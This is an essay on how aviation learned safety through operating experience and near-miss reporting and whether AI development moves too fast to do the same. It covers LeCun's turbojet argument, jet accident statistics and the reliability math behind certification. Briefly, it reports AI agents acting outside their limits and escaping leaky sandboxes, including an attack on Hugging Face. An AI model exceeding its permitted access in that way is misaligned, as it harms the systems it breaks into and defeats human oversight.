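# How long aviation took to learn safety, and whether AI's pace leaves time to do the same

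## The comparison with aviation and how experience becomes safety

Airline travel is now safer than the drive to the airport, but reaching that level of safety took most of a century. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, counts more than 89,000 aeroplane accidents and about 185,000 deaths in civil aviation since the early days of powered flight. He puts a passenger's risk of dying aboard a US airline today below one in 98 million. Much of the improvement came from operating experience, meaning what people learn from a system in real use rather than from tests before its release. After a crash, investigators worked out why it had happened, and manufacturers changed the aircraft.

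Artificial intelligence is much younger than aviation and changes much faster. A passenger jet can stay in service for decades with modest alterations. Developers replace frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, within months, usually with models that can do things the older ones could not. So it is unclear whether AI developers can learn safety the way the airlines did. They would need to gather enough experience before AI systems become able to do serious harm, and that experience would still have to apply to the systems in use by then.

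### LeCun's argument from the turbojet

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI will become safe as the jet engine did. In June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told a press event in Paris that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He said nobody could have answered then because turbojets did not yet exist, but engineers later made them extremely reliable. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported the remark.

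He went further in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year. He compared the fear that the first superintelligent system will escape control as soon as it is switched on to imagining that a company in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people on board without testing it, and hope for the best. Real airliners needed decades of fine tuning. He added that anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. TIME's editors added a note to this answer saying that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made aviation as safe as it is now.

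The argument has four premises:

- Nobody can explain how to make a machine safe before anyone has invented it, so the lack of an explanation today is no proof that human-level AI must be dangerous.
- Complicated machines become safe through long refinement, as airliners did.
- Advanced AI will be a machine of that sort, which engineers can design, test and adjust.
- Engineers will have time for the refinement before the machine can do intolerable harm.

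If all four premises hold, AI should end up about as safe as flying. The point about 1930 is fair, but an engineer that year also had no grounds for promising a safe turbojet. The history of aviation does support the claim about refinement, though with the losses that TIME's editors mentioned. There is a real dispute over whether a trained neural network is enough like a turbine for engineers to refine it in the same way. Even if LeCun is right about all of that, his conclusion still depends on having enough time, and aviation's record can't show that AI will have it, because aviation happened to have the time.

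LeCun stated this premise outright in a public conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said that human-level AI would not arrive as a single event. Engineers would begin with something at the level of a rat or a cat, so "we're going to have some time" to work out how to make the systems safe. He could not imagine even getting onto a good path to human-level intelligence in less than five years. He expected the eventual systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails they could not break, but admitted that designing those objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem".

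In the same answer, he said that an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some humans as one's next jetliner was to blow up. By his own explanation, the jetliner risk is so small because people have worked for decades on the reliability of engines and airframes. Using the same figure for AI assumes that comparable work on AI has already been done.

Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world, while AI has almost no regulation. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance does have to pass careful testing and win government approval, and that chatbots don't because their risk is tiny. His reply works for products with one narrow use, but a general-purpose model isn't limited to one use. His evidence that the risk is tiny was that people had used chatbots for about two years with little harm.

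Critics of his confidence worry that AI abilities change faster than anyone can learn from the last model's failures, and that a first catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that countries should ban superintelligent AI by treaty because it could wipe out humanity.

LeCun's opinion of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, has if anything hardened since 2023, when he called them an off-ramp from the highway towards intelligent machines. He has left Meta for his own company, AMI Labs, which is working on a different kind of system. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April that language models are not the future of AI. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation,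 he said that the field still needed a few conceptual breakthroughs. A podcast episode from May 2026, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, has a segment on his view that language models are "intrinsically unsafe". In September, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he told students in Paris that these models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, and opposed the call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the race between frontier developers.

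None of this has made LeCun anxious. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about incidents that year in which AI agents acted outside their limits. Agents are models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents.

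These statements narrow the turbojet argument a good deal. LeCun expects engineers to spend many years refining a machine that nobody has built yet. He thinks today's language models are unsafe by nature and too limited to threaten humanity, and he does not claim that refinement will make them safe. Someone who rates their abilities higher than he does gets little reassurance from the comparison, and still has to ask whether their developers can learn from failures quickly enough.

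### From a failure to a remedy

The "decades of fine tuning" were made up of many small episodes, most of which followed the same course. Higgins, who studies air safety at the University of North Dakota, gives the example of pilots in an earlier era who forgot to lower the landing gear. They would probably have an accident on landing, and after enough of these accidents the industry installed warning systems.

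The episode begins with exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have appeared. In this example, exposure is the number of landings in aircraft with retractable wheels. Nearly all of them go well. The failure occurs when a busy pilot forgets to lower the wheels and the aircraft slides down the runway on its belly. Detection is easy because the aircraft is left lying on the runway. Diagnosis is harder. A jammed mechanism and a forgetful pilot leave much the same wreck, but a stronger mechanism would not help a forgetful pilot, so investigators have to establish which was the cause. Repair means devising a way to remove the cause, such as a horn that sounds when the pilot cuts the power to land while the wheels are still up. Roll-out means fitting the horn to every aircraft with the same weakness. The learning cycle is the time from the failure until the remedy is in use everywhere.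 Until then, pilots in aircraft without the horn can keep having the same accident.

Forgetting to lower the landing gear is also "totally preventable", in LeCun's phrase, as were many other aviation accidents once someone had diagnosed the cause. LeCun may well be right that competent security engineers would have spotted the leaky sandboxes beforehand. But the developers still have to find the leaks, close them and check every other sandbox for the same flaw, and the agents may be getting better at finding leaks in the meantime.

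The time each step takes varies greatly between technologies. An airline has to bring each aircraft into a hangar to fit a new part, whereas an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for all users at once. But airlines may detect failures sooner. A harmful answer in a private conversation leaves no wreckage, and the log of an agent's unauthorised action may go unread for weeks. Higgins suggests putting a button on every AI product so that users can report unsafe results to both the company and a shared safety body, which would help detect at least the failures that users notice.

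Aviation also found a way to start the cycle without a crash. In 1997 government bodies, airlines and unions in the United States formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members agreed not to compete on safety and to share their data. Analysts now study recordings from ordinary flights as well as from accidents. If approaches to a runway are getting too fast or badly aligned, they can see the trend before a plane lands short or runs off the end. Staff can also report mistakes anonymously without fear of punishment. These faults and near misses are precursors, meaning events that could have become accidents. Precursors are far more common than crashes, so problems show up after far less flying. Sharing the data helps in the same way, because airlines can learn from each other's near misses.

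These arrangements took decades to set up. The first death in an aeroplane was in 1908, an American law created an Air Safety Board in 1938, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team followed almost sixty years after that. Higgins thinks AI companies are now about where the early aviation companies were, each making its own safety efforts and mostly reacting to mistakes. The time LeCun counts on would therefore have to be long enough to build the institutions as well as refine the machines, unless the AI industry can copy aviation's institutions.

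### Relevant experience, and three things to measure

A lot of use does not necessarily produce a lot of useful experience. Suppose an airline has made a million landings in aircraft with fixed wheels, then buys its first aircraft with retractable wheels. Those landings have taught it a lot about brakes, tyres and crosswinds, but nothing about pilots forgetting to lower the wheels, because nobody could make that mistake in the old aircraft.

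Relevant experience is the part of the exposure that still applies to the present system because the design, the conditions of use and the possible failures have not changed much. A change in any of the three can reduce it. For example, an aircraft that has flown only by day over flat country meets new dangers when it flies over mountains at night. For AI, new abilities matter most, because each one gives a model a way to fail that nobody could have observed before.

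LeCun's own reassurances have this problem. He told TIME in 2023 that open-source models had been around for several years without any massive use of them for cyberattacks. Two years later, he told Thompson that not much harm had come from language models. Both remarks were reasonable for systems that mostly wrote text for a person to read. But a record of little harm in conversation is weak evidence that a model with access to a command line is safe, and the attack on Hugging Face came a year after the second remark.

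Some experience can still be useful when a new model appears, though. The landing-gear horn helped on later aircraft too, because pilots still sometimes forgot to lower the wheels. Lessons about leaky sandboxes may also carry over from one AI model to the next. Whether a lesson carries over depends on what caused the failure, so each case has to be examined.

Three quantities determine whether experience can make a technology safe: how much relevant exposure its users have gathered, how long the learning cycle takes, and how soon the design or its abilities change. They apply to jets, driverless cars and language models. In an invented example, a hidden fault causes a failure once in 600,000 flights on average, and the fleet makes 300,000 flights a year. The average wait for the first failure is 1/(*p* × *n*), where *p* is the chance of failure per flight and *n* is the number of flights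 per year, which gives two years. If the learning cycle takes another year and a half, an aircraft type that stays in service for 25 years will fly for more than 21 of them with the fault repaired.

If the manufacturer replaces the type after a single year, the chance that the fault appears in that year is only about 39 percent. Even if it does appear, the repair comes after the type is gone and helps only if the successor has the same weakness.

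Very heavy use can make up for part of this. With a hundred times as many flights, the average wait for the first failure drops from two years to about a week, and popular AI products do collect exposure faster than any airline could. But the learning cycle of a year and a half is still longer than the life of the design, and more use doesn't shorten diagnosis or repair. It also doesn't help with a failure that only becomes possible when the next model gains a new ability, because the relevant exposure starts again from zero.

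## Four generations of passenger jets, 1952 to 2025

Planemakers have changed the basic design of the passenger jet only three times since 1952, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026). This yearly review of accidents to Western-built jets that carry more than 40 people sorts the jets into four generations by how pilots control and navigate them.

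| Generation | First in service | Defining technology | Fatal accidents per million flights (last ten-year average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to a computer, which moves the surfaces on the wings and tail. The computer can keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle even if the pilot tries to exceed them. Engineers call this flight envelope protection.

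Airbus stops plotting a generation once its jets make fewer than a million flights a year, so the first generation's rate dates from around 1980 and the second's from the late 2000s. The other two run to 2025. Airbus averages over ten years because the numbers vary a lot from year to year. For example, accidents destroyed twelve jets in 2024 and six in 2025.

The gaps between generations were 12, 16 and 8 years, and Airbus has counted no fifth generation in the 37 years since 1988. Much newer types, such as the Boeing 787 and the Airbus A350, belong to the fourth. Traffic grew almost twentyfold, from 1.8 million flights in 1965 to 15.8 million in 1995 and 35.2 million in 2025. Fourth-generation jets had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025. Because airlines flew so much on so few basic designs, they could use much of what they had learned from one type when they bought the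 next.

New generations also spread slowly. After 37 years in service, the fourth generation accounts for only 59 percent of flights, and the third accounts for nearly all the rest.

### What the rates count

Airbus begins its count in 1958, after the Comet's early crashes. It excludes terrorism, sabotage, suicide and accidents that investigators have not yet classified. The worst accident of 2025 is among those not yet classified. An Air India Boeing 787 lost engine thrust just after take-off in June and crashed, killing 260 people. The three fatal accidents that Airbus counted for 2025 killed 83 people. Adding the Air India crash would raise that year's rate from 0.09 to 0.11 fatal accidents per million flights.

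The omission also affects the comparison of generations, because all three fatal accidents in the count involved third-generation jets, while the 787 is fourth-generation. One more accident would raise the fourth generation's ten-year average of 0.04 by only 0.005 to 0.01, leaving it well below the third generation's. Airbus has a commercial interest in that result, since its aircraft make 79 percent of fourth-generation flights. It sorts jets by technology rather than age, so Boeing's 737 MAX counts as third generation even though it entered service in 2017.

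The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body for airlines, covers a wider fleet that includes propeller-driven turboprops. IATA (2026) counts eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, including the Air India crash and four accidents involving turboprops. That is 0.21 per million flights, more than double Airbus's figure. IATA's fatal accident rate has also fallen over the long term, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

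### New designs, or experience with old ones?

Airbus credits specific technologies with reducing some kinds of accident. Fatal collisions with terrain, in which the crew fly a working aircraft into the ground, were 87 percent less frequent in the third generation than in the second. Third-generation jets had navigation displays that showed pilots where they were and a warning that sounded if they flew too close to the ground. Fatal losses of control in flight fell by 91 percent from the third generation to the fourth, which Airbus attributes to flight envelope protection. Fatal runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, fell by 60 percent between the same two generations.

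These comparisons reflect both the design of the aircraft and the period in which they flew. The first generation's figure of 2.45 comes from flying in the 1970s, and the fourth's 0.04 from the decade to 2025. In between, airlines changed how they trained and managed people. Crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information and speak up when the captain is making a mistake, became standard in the 1980s, as the third generation arrived. In the 1990s the industry turned to how whole organisations handle risk. A jet from 1965 would probably have had fewer accidents with a modern crew and modern air traffic control, so the new designs cannot account for the whole sixtyfold fall.

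Comparing generations over the same ten years is fairer. In the decade to 2025, third-generation jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, three to four times the fourth generation's rate of 0.04. Differences in the airlines, routes and ages of the two fleets may still explain part of this gap. Two of the three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved freighters. The other was a collision with an army helicopter near Washington, and American investigators found nothing wrong with the aeroplane.

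Over the last 20 years, the share of flights in aircraft with navigation computers and terrain warnings rose from 68 to 99 percent, so the share without them fell from 32 percent to 1. If the equipment prevented every terrain collision and nothing else changed, the rate of these collisions should have fallen by about 97 percent. It fell by 94 percent, so by this rough estimate, the spread of the equipment could explain nearly all of the improvement.

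The loss-of-control rate, by contrast, fell by 72 percent over the same period, more than the move to fourth-generation jets can explain. Even if none of these jets had been flying 20 years ago, moving 59 percent of flights to aircraft with a 91 percent lower rate would have cut the overall rate by only 54 percent. The rest of the decline may have come from the retirement of second-generation jets or from better training.

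Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead measures safety by how likely a passenger is to die after boarding a randomly chosen flight, including in deliberate attacks. According to *Study*, an MIT News article on his 2024 paper with Jan Reig Torra, the risk was one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977. It fell to one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. On average, the risk dropped by about 7 percent a year, which halves it every decade.

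Safety kept improving for decades after the fourth generation of jets appeared. Those jets were replacing older ones throughout that time, so the trend alone can't show how much of the improvement came from newer aircraft and how much from training and regulation. Barnett did not set out to explain the improvement in his paper, but he suggests it came from a mixture of extensive training, the work of American regulators and investigators, and technology such as collision-avoidance systems.

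The differences between countries are better evidence that aircraft design only partly explains safety. In 2018–2022, passengers in the group of countries with the weakest safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best group. Greater use of small propeller aircraft could explain some of this gap, but a large gap remains among jets. According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), African airlines had 5.37 jet accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2021–2025, against 0.14 for airlines in North Asia. The African rate is imprecise because it is based on about three accidents a year. Still, airlines in both regions buy their jets from the same few manufacturers, so a gap that wide must come largely from how people maintain, fly and supervise the aircraft.

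The division between design and experience is also partly artificial. Engineers worked on terrain warnings because crews kept flying into mountains, and by the time they designed the third generation, they knew which accidents killed the most people. A good share of the benefit that Airbus attributes to new designs therefore comes from experience with the old ones.

### When accidents become too rare to teach

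Fourth-generation jets make about 21 million flights a year. At 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, that means 0.84 fatal accidents a year, or one every 14 months. In 1965 the whole industry made only 1.8 million flights. Even at the first generation's final rate of 2.45 per million, which is probably too low for the 1960s, it would have had more than four fatal accidents that year.

Having so few accidents is good for passengers, but it leaves investigators with very little to study. The accidents that do happen have different causes, so lessons about any one cause come even more slowly. By Airbus's count, which excludes the Air India crash, fourth-generation jets have had no fatal terrain collisions or fatal losses of control in ten years.

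Accidents this rare also make it hard to tell whether a remedy works. A training course that halved the risk on these jets would reduce the expected number of fatal accidents over five years from 4.2 to about two. But even if the course did nothing, the chance of seeing two or fewer by luck would be e^(−4.2) × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2²/2), or about 21 percent.

The industry does not learn everything it could from its accidents. Investigations routinely take more than a year. IATA found that governments had completed only 63 percent of the reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 as the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires. The figure was 81 percent in Russia and its neighbours and 19 percent in Africa.

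### Near misses and ordinary flights

Airlines needed more lessons than crashes alone could supply, and an accident in 1974 showed that they could learn from near misses. On 1 December a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators discovered that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to pass detailed warnings to pilots at other airlines.

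The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, funded the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a remedy and asked NASA to run it, because NASA had no power to punish pilots. The system opened on 15 April 1976, sixteen and a half months after the crash. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that worried them. An analyst removes details that might identify the sender, and if the report points to a wider hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can act on it. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts so far.

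That is roughly one alert for every 280 reports. The reports also contributed to larger changes, including crew resource management and a 1981 rule against distracting the crew during critical phases of flight. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

In the 1990s American airlines and the FAA added flight-data monitoring, which can catch problems that no pilot noticed, and no-blame programmes for employees to report their own mistakes. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew who reported themselves after landing on a taxiway in 2017 at an airport with no control tower. They said they could see only the taxiway lights. Water had got into an electrical box and put out the runway lights, a fault that could have misled other crews too.

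The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, formed in 1997, uses this material to choose remedies, which airlines then adopt voluntarily. Since about 2008 it has been able to draw on a shared database, which now includes data from operators responsible for 99 percent of American airline flying. The database helped the team fix a problem with terrain warning systems, one of aviation's most successful inventions. Pilots were reporting that the warnings sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and some had begun to discount them. Analysts found what was causing the false alarms, the team issued two remedies, and reports of false alarms fell. With accident records alone, the team would have learned of the problem only after a crew had ignored a real warning and crashed.

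The team originally aimed to cut the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 80 percent in ten years, and the risk fell by 83 percent. *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, credits the team's measures. The FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other work. That seems right, because the risk would have halved over those ten years anyway if it had followed Barnett's worldwide trend. American airlines did much better, which suggests that the programme helped, but there was no comparable group of airlines without it to check this against.

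### The warnings before the Washington collision

Having the data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter hit an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, then reviewed earlier records and found that aeroplanes and helicopters had come close to each other 15,214 times in 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically (Michigan Public, 2025).

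That is about two very close encounters a month for more than three years. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system the FAA "could have used any time", FlightGlobal reported. Officials had looked at the near-collisions one case at a time. The pattern is easier to see after the crash, and the FAA holds data on many airports, but it was also supposed to review helicopter routes every year, and investigators found no evidence that it had done so, according to Gizmodo.

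Years without a collision had also led controllers and helicopter crews at the airport to treat a shortcut as normal. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see aeroplanes and keep clear of them. The rules required a crew to spot the other aircraft before offering to do this, but one army instructor admitted that he sometimes offered before he had seen it, if he knew it was far away. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the instructor on the helicopter that crashed had probably picked up the same habit.

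The NTSB finished its investigation a year after the collision and made 50 safety recommendations. Six months after that, in July 2026, Homendy was still pressing for action on them (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

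## The one-in-a-billion-hours rule and what a clean record proves

Near-miss reports and flight recordings help only once an aircraft is flying, but a new type carries passengers before it has much operating experience, so regulators want evidence in advance that its systems won't cause a crash. American rules require any catastrophic failure of those systems to be "extremely improbable". A failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance on the rule, describes an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to happen in the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type. If engineers calculate a probability, it should be on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less.

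The limit applies separately to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. Less serious failures have looser limits, such as about one in ten million hours for a failure that could kill or badly injure a few people.

The number applies alongside an older principle, fail-safe design, under which no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. A calculation that meets the number also isn't enough for the FAA if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

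### Where the billion came from

British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure for Concorde, starting in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10 percent of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. All system failures together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking the total by adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since.

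Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, a trade-press article, starts instead from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, so the same target is a fourfold improvement. Both accounts derive the one-in-a-billion figure from a rough accident rate and two round-number guesses.

The guesses have held up well. On the rough assumption that an average flight lasts two hours, the fourth generation's rate of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights is one per 50 million hours from all causes. The British target allowed one per ten million hours from system failures alone.

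### Three billion hours without a failure

Confirming from experience that a system meets the rule would take billions of hours. Suppose the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λ*n*), which drops to 5 percent when λ*n* = ln 20, or about 3. After *n* clean hours, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*, because a system with a higher rate would have had more than a 95 percent chance of failing by then. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁹ requires three billion clean hours. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* and the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

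The world's jets made 35.2 million flights in 2025. If each lasted two hours, they flew about 70 million hours that year, and at that rate it would take them 43 years to fly three billion. If flights averaged three hours, it would take 28 years. Fourth-generation jets have made 293 million flights since 1988, or roughly 590 million hours at two hours each. That is a fifth of the requirement, even counting all those aircraft as a single design.

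A real design would need much longer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that a failure expected once in a billion hours has about a 0.1 chance of occurring in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies about 100 million flying hours, and at that pace the fleet would need 900 years to fly 3 billion.

They also asked how far ahead anyone can predict from a clean record. Suppose an observer starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After *t*₀ clean hours, this observer should put the chance of another *t* hours without a failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting a further million. The observer can be 95 percent confident of only another *t*₀/19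 hours, which is about 53 hours for this system.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this much ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers know something about what they have built. So they also worked out how strong an observer's prior belief would have to be for 1,000 clean hours to justify a 50 percent chance of surviving a million. In one example, the observer had to put that chance at 46 percent before the test, so the test raised it by only four points.

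### Why testing software doesn't get there

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, came to the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight computer with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than the FAA's limit. A single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Even at the FAA's limit, those copies would need 34 years to collect three billion hours without a failure.

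Computers have become much cheaper since 1993, and a million simulated copies could now finish the job in about four months. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to judge whether each output was correct. The test inputs also have to come up as often as they would in real use. Software fails when a particular combination of inputs exposes a mistake in its design. If that combination turns up once in a billion hours, the people who wrote the simulator may well have left it out, and then no number of simulated hours will reveal the fault.

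Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't save enough time either. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment on six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

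A repair can also introduce a new fault, so after each repair testers need another long clean run before they can be confident that the software is at least as good as it was. This complicates learning from failures, because every repair creates a slightly different system with a shorter record.

Some engineers hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority answer. If three versions each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given run, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about three in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. An input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others too. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would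 need about as many hours of testing as they would for a single program.

### How manufacturers meet the rule

Aircraft manufacturers mostly calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the measured failure rates of individual parts, rather than waiting for one to happen. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps, either of which can move the flight controls, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can confirm that rate in a few hundred thousand hours of use. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is ten times lower than the rule allows.

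The calculation fails if the backup pump is already broken and nobody has noticed. If a pump can stay broken for 1,000 hours before a mechanic checks it, the chance that it has failed by the time the crew need it can reach 1 percent, and the combined failure rate can rise to 10⁻⁷. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to eliminate hidden failures where practical, and otherwise accepts up to a one-in-a-thousand chance that one is present. The pumps may also fail together because of a fire, a fluid leak or the same bad repair. If the manufacturer cannot show that failures are independent, they count as a single failure, and no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

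Engineers look for such links through fault analysis. They go through every function of the aircraft, ask what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned, and trace which combinations of broken parts could cause it. The method works on an aircraft that has never flown, provided the engineers know how a failure in one part spreads to the others. If they overlook a link, the final probability will be the same as if the link did not exist.

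Software errors are not assigned a probability. Testing every possible state of a complex system may be impossible, so the FAA accepts a controlled development process instead. The manufacturer writes down the system's requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The more harm a malfunction could do, the more rigorous this work has to be. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were asking for a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that could not establish it.

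They had some support from the regulators. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, who headed avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, as admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified anyway. The A320 began the fourth generation of jets, which turned out to be the safest. The lack of proof in the 1980s meant that nobody could know how safe the aircraft was until airlines had flown it a great deal, not that it was dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about very reliable systems in general.

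Manufacturers can also point to the service history of an earlier system. The FAA expects them to list the differences between the old system and the new one and explain why the old record still applies. For catastrophic failures, both the design and the operating conditions have to be very similar. This is difficult to show for software because, according to Littlewood and Strigini, nobody has a convincing way to measure how alike two programs are.

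| Evidence | Do engineers have to understand the design? | Does the design have to stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Yes, to show that failures are independent | No, but they must check independence after each change |
| Component data | Less, because they can count failures | Yes, for that component and its conditions of use |
| Fault analysis | Yes | No, but they must redo the affected parts |
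| Controlled development | Yes, well enough to write and check requirements | No, but they must verify each change |
| Similarity to earlier types | Yes, to judge which differences matter | Yes, in every respect that affects the failure |

Engineers working on a fast-changing technology could therefore still use fault analysis and controlled development, if they understood each new design well enough to repeat this work for it. Otherwise they would have to rely on the operating record, which would be short because the design keeps changing.

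Designers can also rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, plant designers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. By the 3/*n* calculation, 30,000 demands without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000, and that is a practical amount of testing. The approach works only if the other mechanisms can still stop an accident when the software fails.

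### How many hours prior evidence can save

A Bayesian would reply that an assessor should use all this other evidence rather than start from ignorance. But engineers may choose a flattering prior belief and then mistake it for a result. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to prevent this. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes how an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as being 90 percent sure that the failure rate is below some value. The method then finds the most pessimistic answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to driverless cars, whose developers face a similar shortage of test miles, and reports that limited prior knowledge can support useful claims.

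For the one-in-a-billion rule, the saving depends almost entirely on how confident the assessor is to begin with. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the rate is no higher than 10⁻¹⁰, ten times better than required. In the worst case, the other 10 percent of her belief sits just above 10⁻⁹, where a clean record takes longest to rule it out. After *n* clean hours, the odds that the system meets the rule are

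(0.9 × e^(−*n*/10¹⁰)) / (0.1 × e^(−*n*/10⁹)).

She reaches 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, after about 830 million hours. That is far fewer than three billion, but on the two-hour assumption it is still more than the whole fourth generation has flown. If she starts at 50 percent, she needs 3.3 billion hours, so her starting belief doesn't reduce the flying required. If she starts at 94 percent, she needs about 210 million hours, and at 95 percent she needs none because she already has the required confidence.

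Even the 90 percent is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90 percent, a manufacturer would need eight earlier products, each shown to have met the same extreme target.

Conservative methods can also show how much old experience counts after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a driverless car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. An assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter and wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 traffic scenarios. After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, she can be 84.4 percent confident.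 Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more clean summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't settle whether summer is more dangerous.

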